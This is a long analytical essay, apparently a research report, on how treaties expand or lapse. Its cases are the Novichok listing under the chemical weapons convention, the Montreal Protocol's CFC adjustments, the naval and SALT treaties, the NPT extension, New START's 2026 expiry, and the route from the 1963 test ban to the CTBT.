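In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. The council recommended the addition in January 2019. Russia meanwhile made its own proposal, which included carbamate nerve agents that American military researchers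 had studied during the Cold War.

An objection took the matter out of the fast procedure, so the conference had to decide. On 27 November 2019 it adopted a version of both proposals by consensus, adding four entries to Schedule 1. These were the first change to the schedules since the convention began, and they took effect on 7 June 2020 without any government having to ratify them.

Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, so the change strengthened verification without widening the ban. The major powers gave up little, since the new entries had hardly any commercial use. Russia could object to the decision but could not veto it alone. It also got some of the chemicals it had proposed onto the list, which probably helped it accept the rest.

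### How the Montreal Protocol tightens a limit

The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols. They would freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

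Each limit applies to a weighted total. A government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. A country that consumed 35,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 45,000 of CFC-12 and 25,000 of CFC-113 in 1986 would have a baseline of 35,000 + 45,000 + (0.8 × 25,000) = 100,000 weighted tonnes. Under the 1987 terms, it could still consume 50,000 weighted tonnes in 2000.

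The protocol required the parties to reassess these limits starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports by expert panels. The first panels reported in 1989. The scientific panel found that the agreed cuts would not stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and the technology panel found that countries could cut the controlled CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000.

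A proposed adjustment has to reach the parties six months before they meet, and they must first seek consensus on it. Under the rules in force in 1990, if consensus failed, they could adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided that this majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. A few large consumers could therefore block an adjustment together, but a small consumer could not block one alone. An amendment agreed that year replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

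At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to cut CFCs by 50 percent from 1995, 85 percent from 1997 and 100 percent from 2000. They decided by consensus, and have never put an adjustment to a vote. The new limits bound all parties from 7 March 1991, six months after the UN circulated them, without ratification. A government that objected could avoid them only by leaving the protocol, which required a year's notice. In November 1992, after the panels had reported ozone losses outside the polar regions, the parties brought the end date forward to 1996.

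The table shows the annual limits for the country with a baseline of 100,000 weighted tonnes, leaving out small exemptions such as those for essential uses.

| Year | 1987 terms | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 1997 | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure applies only to chemicals that the protocol already controls. In London the parties also added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, but this took an amendment that bound only the states that ratified it.

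Eliminating CFCs was expensive, and the United States and the European Community were the largest producers. But a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they expected to sell the substitutes. The London meeting also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, which helped persuade China and India to join.

### Which features recur

The next table compares the most important addition in each case. Separability is how easily governments could settle the new issue without reopening other disputes.

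| Addition | Decision rule | Technical input | Separability | Cost to major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Consensus, then ratification | ICRC expert meetings | High: a protocol of its own | Low: no mass production |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Consensus of 35 states | Military advisers in delegations, no standing panel | Medium: separate talks, but linked to the wider Helsinki process | Moderate: inspections on Soviet territory |
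| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | Agreement and ratification by all consultative parties | Research committee | High: territorial claims already set aside | Low: no mines |
| Nerve agents, 2019 | Two-thirds if consensus fails, no ratification | OPCW evaluation | High: entries on a list | Low: few legitimate uses |
| CFC phase-out, 1990 | Two-thirds with half of consumption, no ratification | Standing expert panels | High: dates and percentages | High, but falling as substitutes appeared |

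In most of these cases, the new issue was easy to separate and the major powers had to give up little. Stockholm and Montreal are more impressive because they imposed real burdens. In Stockholm, a new Soviet leadership had decided it could bear them, and in Montreal, industry had a profitable alternative.

Majority voting was available in only two cases, and governments reached consensus in both. The vote may still have mattered, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain. Removing the need for ratification had a clearer effect, which was to bring obligations into force faster. The CFC phase-out became binding less than nine months after the parties agreed to it, and the nerve-agent entries in a little over six months. The laser protocol and the Antarctic mining ban, which both needed ratification, took almost three years and more than six years.

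Technical advice seems to help most when it answers a question governments have already agreed to act on. The Montreal panels told the parties how fast they could cut chemicals they had promised to reduce. The BWC's verification experts also did serious work, but the protocol that followed failed.

### What five successes can prove

These five cases show that review procedures can produce new obligations, but not how often they do, because the cases were chosen for having succeeded. Estimating the success rate would require knowing how many treaties tried such procedures. Features that recur in the five cases may also be common among failures.

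Comparing attempts within one treaty is more informative, because the forum and the decision rule stay nearly the same. CCW parties banned blinding lasers within three weeks in 1995, failed on anti-vehicle mines in 2006 and could not agree to negotiate on autonomous weapons in 2026. The attempt on autonomous weapons had a framework designed for new protocols, a subject that could be handled separately and three years of expert work. The main difference was that the United States and Russia did not want binding limits on weapons they value. Relations between them were also much worse in 2026 than in 1995, so the military value of the weapons may not be the whole explanation.

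It is also easy to misjudge in hindsight how much a government gave up by accepting a rule. Observers may conclude from its acceptance that it gave up little, which makes the explanation circular. Before Perry's announcement in September 1995, an analyst looking at the American laser programmes could reasonably have predicted that the United States would block the ban. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to estimate before each conference what governments would give up, and include the treaties that never grew.

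## Do expiry dates and renegotiation clauses produce follow-on treaties?

None of the five agreements that grew through review procedures had an expiry date, so their members could leave an unresolved question for a later meeting. In arms control, expiry dates have led to new or extended treaties when every government whose consent was needed preferred limits to no limits. When one government had decided it would do better without limits, they ended on the expiry date.

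### Why governments accept a short term

A short term limits how long a government has to live with a bad bargain. In Koremenos's formal model, states use finite terms more when the future is uncertain and when they are averse to risk, and less when renegotiating is burdensome.

A simple example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a treaty gives two states 10 units of benefit each per year, and a later shock is equally likely to shift the split to 16 and 4 in either state's favour. Under a permanent treaty, each state still expects 10 but may be stuck with 4. Under a short-term treaty, they renegotiate after the shock and each gets 10 again but loses 1 to bargaining, leaving 9. A government that cares only about the average would choose the permanent treaty, while one that could not tolerate ending up with 4 would choose the short-term treaty.

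States may also be unsure how a treaty will divide its benefits until they have tried it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) describes states learning this from experience and then renegotiating. This works less well when results vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the treaty ("noise"), because the parties then learn little from watching it operate.

The treaty data fit this account. In Koremenos's random sample, over 80 percent of economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. Among the sample's 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, were far more likely than treaties to face high uncertainty and to have an end date.

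Koremenos also warns against counting every expired agreement as a failure. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus farm goods in about a decade, changing the list of goods and adding more precise terms. The coffee agreements ended after prices had stabilised and the Cold War was over, when the American government no longer needed them.

Her data cover how states design agreements, but not how often an expired arms treaty gets a successor or whether the successor is stricter. It is also much easier to arrange a new sale of cotton than a new limit on missiles.

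A deadline also gives each government leverage, because it can demand better terms in return for renewing. The government that would lose least if the treaty lapsed can demand the most. But a demand is credible only if the government making it would let the treaty end.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships of five powers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. They capped the size of individual cruisers, the next largest type of warship, but not each navy's total cruiser tonnage, so naval competition moved to cruisers.

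The treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years. It would stay in force until at least the end of 1936, and any party could then end it for everyone by giving two years' notice.

An attempt to limit cruisers failed at Geneva in 1927, mainly because the Americans and the British disagreed. Two new leaders, President Herbert Hoover and Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald, settled most of that dispute in 1929. The five powers met in London in January 1930, more than a year before the technical conference was due, so the review clause did not bring them together. The end of the building holiday probably mattered more, because they would have had to start paying for new battleships from 1931.

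The London treaty extended the holiday to 1936 and limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. These added limits widened the agreement's scope, but France and Italy did not accept them.

The 1930 treaty's short term helped to win over Japan, which wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. The treaty allowed Japan 108,400 tons and the United States 180,000, a ratio of about 60 percent. But the Americans agreed to delay their last three ships, so they would have only 150,000 tons by 1935, and Japan would have 72 percent of that. The parties also had to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement, and the 1930 treaty would not prejudice any party's position there. The Japanese government could therefore tell its naval critics that it had not accepted the lower ratio permanently.

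Those critics had gained power by the time the date arrived, and Japan had conquered Manchuria and announced it was leaving the League of Nations. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. A year later, at a second London conference, it demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and walked out in January 1936 when they refused. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March, but it limited only the size of ships and guns. All the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

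Japan would probably have left a permanent treaty too, since it was willing to leave the League of Nations. The notice period gave the other powers two years' warning, but the 1930 compromise had set a date by which the Japanese navy could prepare its demands.

### From the Interim Agreement to SALT II

According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the 1972 Interim Agreement would last five years unless a more complete agreement replaced it sooner, and Article VII obliged both sides to continue active negotiations. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines and the United States only 710, so in September 1972 both houses of Congress asked the president to seek a replacement treaty that did not leave American forces with lower limits.

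The United States tried to increase the pressure by linking the talks to the ABM Treaty. It declared that failure to reach a more complete agreement within five years could jeopardise its supreme interests, which would give it grounds to withdraw from the treaty.

Negotiations on SALT II began in November 1972. Two years later, in Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side. Their negotiators then got stuck on cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber. In March 1977, about six months before the deadline, President Carter proposed much deeper cuts, which the Soviets quickly rejected.

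The two governments missed the deadline. On 23 September 1977 the United States announced that it would keep observing the Interim Agreement while talks continued, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviets made a similar announcement two days later. The United States did not carry out its threat to leave the ABM Treaty. The threat had become hard to believe because the United States had already put its only missile-defence site on inactive status, so it would have gained little by withdrawing and would have freed the Soviets to build more defences.

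Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, more than twenty months after the deadline. It went further than the Interim Agreement by setting equal ceilings, counting bombers and limiting missiles with multiple warheads. But the Senate never voted on it, and both countries observed its main limits only as a matter of policy until the United States decided in 1986 to stop doing so.

Article VII probably did little to bring about SALT II. NTI explains that the governments called the agreement "interim" because they already intended to keep negotiating. The parallel announcements of 1977 were more useful because they kept the old limits in place until a new text was ready, but they also removed most of the time pressure.

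### The NPT becomes permanent

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed an NPT of unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany resisted permanently giving up nuclear weapons under a treaty whose effects on their security and civil nuclear industries they could not foresee. As a compromise, the negotiators agreed that 25 years after the treaty entered into force, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Koremenos uses the NPT as the main case study for her learning model.

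The conference opened in New York in April 1995. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite and unconditional extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries proposed successive 25-year periods, with a review at the end of each, so that the nuclear powers would have to keep earning the treaty's renewal. A single fixed period was the riskiest choice, because the treaty did not provide for a second conference to extend it again.

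More than 100 states, a clear majority of the parties, sponsored a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension. They could have won a vote, but a large dissenting minority would have damaged the treaty. South Africa suggested attaching a set of principles to the extension. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, assembled a package that the parties adopted without a vote on 11 May.

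In return for permanence, the non-nuclear states received three things:

- a stronger review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings in most of the years between;
- a set of disarmament principles, which included a test-ban treaty by 1996, early talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals;
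- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states wanted and which the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored.

None of these was a condition of the extension, so the treaty would remain permanent even if the nuclear powers did nothing. The principles also called for "utmost restraint" from the nuclear powers until a test ban took effect. China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the conference closed, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the talks on nuclear material never started, and the unkept promise on the Middle East helped cause later review conferences to fail.

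The non-nuclear states had given up their power to decide how long the treaty would last. The value of that power is disputable. The nuclear powers had made promises to win broad support in 1995, and they might have had to make more in 2020 if the treaty had instead been extended for 25 years at a time. But the treaty restrains each non-nuclear state's neighbours, so letting it lapse would have harmed many of the states threatening to do so. I would therefore not expect the threat to have forced large cuts in nuclear arsenals, although it could probably have secured further reporting or more serious talks.

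### New START from signature to expiry

New START itself succeeded a treaty with an expiry date, the 1991 START treaty, which lapsed along with its inspections on 5 December 2009. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) recounts that the United States and Russia wanted to restore verification and signed New START the following April, after nearly a year of negotiation. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told Congress that without a treaty the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing". The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, after the Obama administration produced a revised plan to spend an average of $8.5 billion a year on the nuclear weapons complex.

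The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Article XIV set a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. It required the parties to consider an extension if either raised the issue, but it didn't require them to negotiate a successor.

The United States and Russia tried several times anyway to agree on new limits. Putin rejected President Obama's proposal for a further one-third cut in 2013, and talks in 2020 produced no agreement. The first Trump administration resisted extending New START while it tried to bring China into the negotiations. President Biden and Putin then extended the treaty for the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired. This kept the existing limits but added no new ones, and it used the only extension the treaty allowed.

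The United States broke off a dialogue on strategic stability after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended data exchanges and inspections but said it would respect the central limits. The State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that the Americans were not interested because they did not want to restrict their own arsenal while China was expanding its forces. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

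### What Washington and Moscow have done since

Accounts differ on whether any informal restraint followed. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that there were no unofficial understandings and no talks on a new agreement. Even if the deal existed, the six months ended in August without a public replacement.

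Each government has since asked for wider talks on terms that suit it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February that Washington would seek three-way talks with Russia and China (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the United States for the treaty's end (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In October he called the situation extremely dangerous and insisted that future talks take account of the British and French arsenals.

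Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Only the last of the four points in their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". It sets no limits, dates or format for the talks.

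The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, though the summit might bring detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). A week after the summit, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) quoted Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying that diplomats would continue the work but no separate three-way consultations were planned yet.

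China's position may have softened slightly. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But on the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping China's own build-up, and said this would be hard for him.

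A smaller agreement looks more likely than a successor to New START. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before missile launches. Russia already exchanges such notices with each of the other two under existing agreements. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* calls for Washington and Moscow to keep the central limits during talks that also cover shorter-range weapons and missile defences. Those subjects matter, but adding them would make a quick agreement harder.

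### When a deadline helps

| Agreement | Deadline | Position at the deadline | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties | 31 December 1936 | New treaty without Japan or tonnage limits | Naval arms race |
| Interim Agreement | 3 October 1977 | Parallel pledges to keep the old limits | SALT II signed in 1979, never ratified |
| NPT | Conference in 1995 | Treaty made permanent | Treaty still in force |
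| START | 5 December 2009 | Successor still under negotiation | New START in force from February 2011 |
| New START, first term | 5 February 2021 | Five-year extension | Limits kept until 2026 |
| New START, extended term | 5 February 2026 | No agreed replacement | Promise of a dialogue in November 2026 |

Governments met the deadline when they only had to decide whether to extend an existing treaty, as with the NPT in 1995 and New START in 2021, but they were late when they had to negotiate new limits. This happened even in 2009, when the United States and Russia both wanted a treaty. A deadline can therefore force a decision on renewal, but it is a poor way to get a complicated negotiation finished.

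One remedy is to keep the old limits in force while the parties negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did informally in 1977. This prevents the limits from lapsing by accident, but it lets a party that likes the old terms delay indefinitely. This remedy would probably not have preserved New START's limits in 2026, because the United States could have accepted Putin's offer and chose not to.

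Expiry also makes it politically easier to abandon limits. To leave the ABM Treaty, President George W. Bush had to give six months' notice and explain his reasons. An American president who no longer wanted New START's limits only had to wait until the treaty expired in February 2026.

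## How did the 1963 partial test ban lead to the 1996 comprehensive ban?

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In the preamble they also promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests. The treaty had no expiry date, no standing consultative body and no scheduled reviews. Governments took another 33 years to agree on a ban that covered underground tests, and that treaty is still not in force.

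| Treaty | What it prohibits | Means of checking | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | National technical means | October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means, with on-site measurement added in 1990 | December 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, 1976 | Single civil explosions above 150 kilotons | Data exchange and some observers, with more measurement added in 1990 | December 1990 |
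| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Global sensor network and on-site inspections | Not in force |

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. A well-contained underground test releases almost none, so foreign observers must rely on the vibrations it sends through the ground, and earthquakes produce those too. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) reports that the British proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. The network would identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. A kiloton is the energy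 of 1,000 tons of chemical explosive, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15.

Inspectors would have to visit the site of any event the network could not identify. The Soviets expected about 20 such events a year, and the Americans about 100. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the network could locate an event only to within about five miles, which would leave inspectors nearly 80 square miles to search.

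Some of the American technical evidence was unreliable. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected a 1.7-kiloton underground test in 1957 no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories also published studies of how a country could muffle an underground explosion. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) argues that these laboratory scientists meant to undermine the negotiations. Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign from 1988 to 1992 and is not a neutral historian, but the muffling studies did help persuade President Eisenhower to offer only a partial ban in 1960.

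By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how many inspections to allow each year. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984) gives the original American demand as ten to twenty. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* recounts that the United States came down to ten and then to seven, while the Soviet Union would not go above three. The American delegate presented seven as a move towards the Soviet position, according to the record of the ENDC, the Geneva committee where the talks took place.

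Progress in seismology could help more than a concession on the quota of three or seven inspections. If sensors left 50 events a year on Soviet territory unexplained, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would find the test 14 percent of the time and three would find it 6 percent. If better sensors cut the unexplained events to 15, three inspections would find the test 20 percent of the time. Real inspectors would do better than this because they would choose the most suspicious events.

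The dispute was also political. The Soviets saw inspections as a cover for spying, while President Kennedy's military chiefs and some senators opposed a full ban. On 2 July 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Western insistence on inspections made an underground ban impossible, and offered a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had made the American, British and Soviet governments more eager for an agreement, and they signed the treaty on 5 August.

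The negotiators were probably too pessimistic about seismology. Console writes that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would apparently have monitored the world down to magnitude 3 instead of the expected magnitude 4. Each step on that scale is a tenfold change in ground motion.

### Two threshold treaties and a failed negotiation

Underground testing continued. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, record an American test of nearly five megatons in 1971 and a Soviet one of four megatons in 1973. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, ended tests of that size by limiting yields to 150 kilotons. This was still ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and left plenty of room to develop weapons. John Edmonds, who later led the British delegation in test-ban talks, said the treaty imposed "no serious limitation", and the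 Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal called it a "disgraceful conspiracy".

The treaty did not cover civil explosions, such as those for digging canals, even though weapons designers could have learned from these explosions too. In 1976 the two governments signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which applied the same limit to each civil explosion and allowed observers at some of the largest groups of explosions. It also provided for a Joint Consultative Commission, modelled on the SCC, to discuss compliance questions and possible amendments.

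Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990. The United States had ended its civil nuclear explosions in 1977 and the Soviet Union had stopped by 1989, so the commission never had one to examine. The negotiations may have been more useful than the commission. Johnson notes that the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev thought the 1976 treaty tested his government's willingness to accept intrusive verification and may have prepared the way for later treaties.

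In October 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a comprehensive ban. The Soviets wanted to keep civil explosions legal and to delay the treaty until France and China joined, and they resisted intrusive verification. During the first year they agreed to a moratorium on civil explosions and moved closer to the Western position on inspections.

The main obstacles then came from Washington. The weapons laboratories said they needed occasional tests to be sure stockpiled weapons were safe and reliable, and other opponents warned that the Soviets could cheat with small explosions. President Carter tried to satisfy them by proposing a ban of only five years, then three, with an exception for very small explosions, but this pleased nobody. The talks slowed after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister and Iranian revolutionaries seized American diplomats.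 They stopped after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, and his administration formally withdrew in 1982.

### Measuring explosions on each other's soil

The Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit and argued that it needed better ways to measure their tests. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing, hoping that other countries would follow. None did, and he resumed testing after 19 months.

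During the pause, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near the main test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Over 14 months the stations recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons and a small earthquake. Johnson reports that the experiment showed regional stations could detect a 1-kiloton explosion even if the tester muffled it. The Reagan administration opposed the project, although some State Department officials helped with it.

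The American and Soviet governments carried out their own joint verification experiment in 1988. Each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, first in Nevada in August and then in Kazakhstan in September. To calculate the yield, scientists put a cable in a hole near the device and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it. They also took seismic measurements to compare the two methods.

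In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols to the 1974 and 1976 treaties. The protocols allowed each country to measure the other's weapons tests on site if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors to study the geology for those planned above 35 kilotons. In 1963 the two sides had failed to agree on a handful of inspections. The protocols greatly strengthened verification but left the 150-kiloton limit unchanged. The Soviets held their last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the protocols took effect, so the Americans never used them to measure a Soviet weapons test.

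### The Group of Scientific Experts

A less conspicuous body, the Group of Scientific Experts, had been working on verification since 1976. After a meeting of seismologists in Geneva in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would lead to nothing concrete, and they wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group on 22 July 1976 to consider how countries could cooperate in detecting and identifying seismic events.

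The group's task was to specify a network of stations, a way of sending their data, and centres to process it, not to negotiate a ban. Experts from 21 members of the conference, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and from six invited countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviets and most of their allies missed the first session but came to later ones.

The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of every signal a station detected, including its arrival time, strength and main frequency. Level II was mostly the full waveform, which stations would send only on request because it was far larger. In early trials in 1978, analysts read the Level I measurements off paper records by eye and sent them by telex over the channels weather services used.

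Three large trials followed, using mainly natural earthquakes:

| Trial | What stations sent | Where analysts processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I summaries, mostly over weather-service channels | Experimental international centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full waveforms, over faster links | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Seismic data at first, later also data from other types of sensor | One prototype centre in Arlington |

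Politics and technology both affected what the group could test. In August 1986, the year after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full waveforms, and the 1991 trial did so. According to Console, the volume of data was 3.1 megabytes a day in 1991, compared with 36 gigabytes today.

The third trial began while governments were negotiating the CTBT. Its plan had 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones. The treaty kept this structure, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. The total of 170 seismic stations happens to match the top of the range the British proposed in 1958. The treaty also provided for networks to detect underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material, and their designers followed the seismic model.

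More than 50 countries took part in the third trial, and its centre analysed over 99,000 seismic events. By early 2002 the centre's staff had transferred its software to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna, where many of the group's members continued their work.

The evidence that the group influenced the treaty is strong, because negotiators used the system it had tested. Most of the SCC's record lacks such a link between a standing body and a later agreement. Most of the detailed accounts of the group come from former members, such as Console and Ringdal, and may exaggerate its importance, but the station plans and the software support their main claim.

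The group also kept meeting through the worst years of the Cold War, including after 1980, when there were no test-ban negotiations. It had long mandates, chose its own chairmen and relied on national institutes that paid for stations and staff. Because it did not decide whether a country had cheated, governments risked little by letting it continue. For the same reason, it could not make them negotiate, and its first 17 years of work produced no test ban.

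By the 1990s, doubts about seismic detection were a weaker excuse for refusing a ban. In 1968 Norway and the United States agreed to build NORSAR, a large group of linked seismic sensors in Norway, to record Soviet tests. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, scientists checked NORSAR's records against American and Soviet test lists after the Cold War and found that it had registered every test on them.

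Others have since tried to copy the approach. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a similar group within the UN system. The group would develop ways to verify disarmament but not design a system for a particular treaty. That limit would make the group easier for governments to accept, but it might give the experts less to test.

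### From an amendment conference to a full ban

The 1963 treaty let a third of its parties require a conference on any proposed amendment. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed adding underground tests to the ban. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, helped them collect the signatures they needed, and the conference met in New York in January 1991.

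An amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain had said they would refuse. The conference could only agree to let its president continue consultations and perhaps reconvene it, which it did by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions. Johnson thinks the possibility of another conference was a useful means of pressure, but there is little sign that it affected the governments that opposed a ban.

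Events at the test sites and in national politics mattered more. In February 1989, two Soviet underground tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a protest movement that drew tens of thousands of people and, by Johnson's account, forced Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. Gorbachev declared a new moratorium in October 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in April 1992, shortly after the Greens won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections.

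President Bush opposed a testing moratorium, but Congress imposed one by attaching a nine-month pause to a bill that funded energy and water projects, including some in Bush's home state of Texas. The Senate passed the amendment by 55 votes to 40, and Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992 while objecting to the limits on testing. The law allowed up to 15 further tests and required the government to seek a comprehensive ban by September 1996. President Clinton extended the pause in July 1993, which also stopped British testing because Britain used the Nevada site.

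Negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994, and the promise at the 1995 NPT conference to finish by 1996 added pressure. In 1995 the United States and France accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, dropping the idea of allowing tests below a threshold. The final text settled the old inspection dispute without a quota. A country can request an inspection at any time, but 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve it.

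India blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Supporters of the text took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions.

### Did the partial ban help or delay the full one?

The 1963 treaty can be seen as a first step. It committed its parties to seek a full ban, established that governments could restrict testing by treaty, and protected people from fallout. It can also be seen as a setback, because it moved testing out of sight and so removed the public pressure that might have ended testing altogether. Johnson takes this second view, but accepts that the treaty was worth having for public health.

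The number of tests supports some of her argument. By the end of 1958 the United States had conducted 197 tests, the Soviet Union 103 and Britain 21. After a pause, the three conducted about 200 more between September 1961 and the end of 1962, bringing the total to roughly 525, an average of 29 a year since 1945. By 1996 the world total was above 2,000, so nearly three quarters of all tests came after 1962, at more than 40 a year. France and China, which had refused to join the treaty, conducted roughly 250 of the tests after 1962.

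The comparison changes if it starts from the peak in 1961 and 1962, when the three governments carried out about 150 tests a year, far above the later average. Some of that rush was probably temporary, since each side was making up for the pause. The figures show that the treaty did not stop weapons development, but we cannot tell from them how many tests there would have been without it.

Public pressure fell after 1963 and revived in Kazakhstan when underground tests leaked radiation. But the French case suggests that anger about fallout would not have ended testing by itself. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 despite protests and a case that Australia and New Zealand brought to the International Court of Justice. It then tested underground for another two decades. The United States and the Soviet Union would probably also have moved their tests underground if the fallout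 had become politically intolerable.

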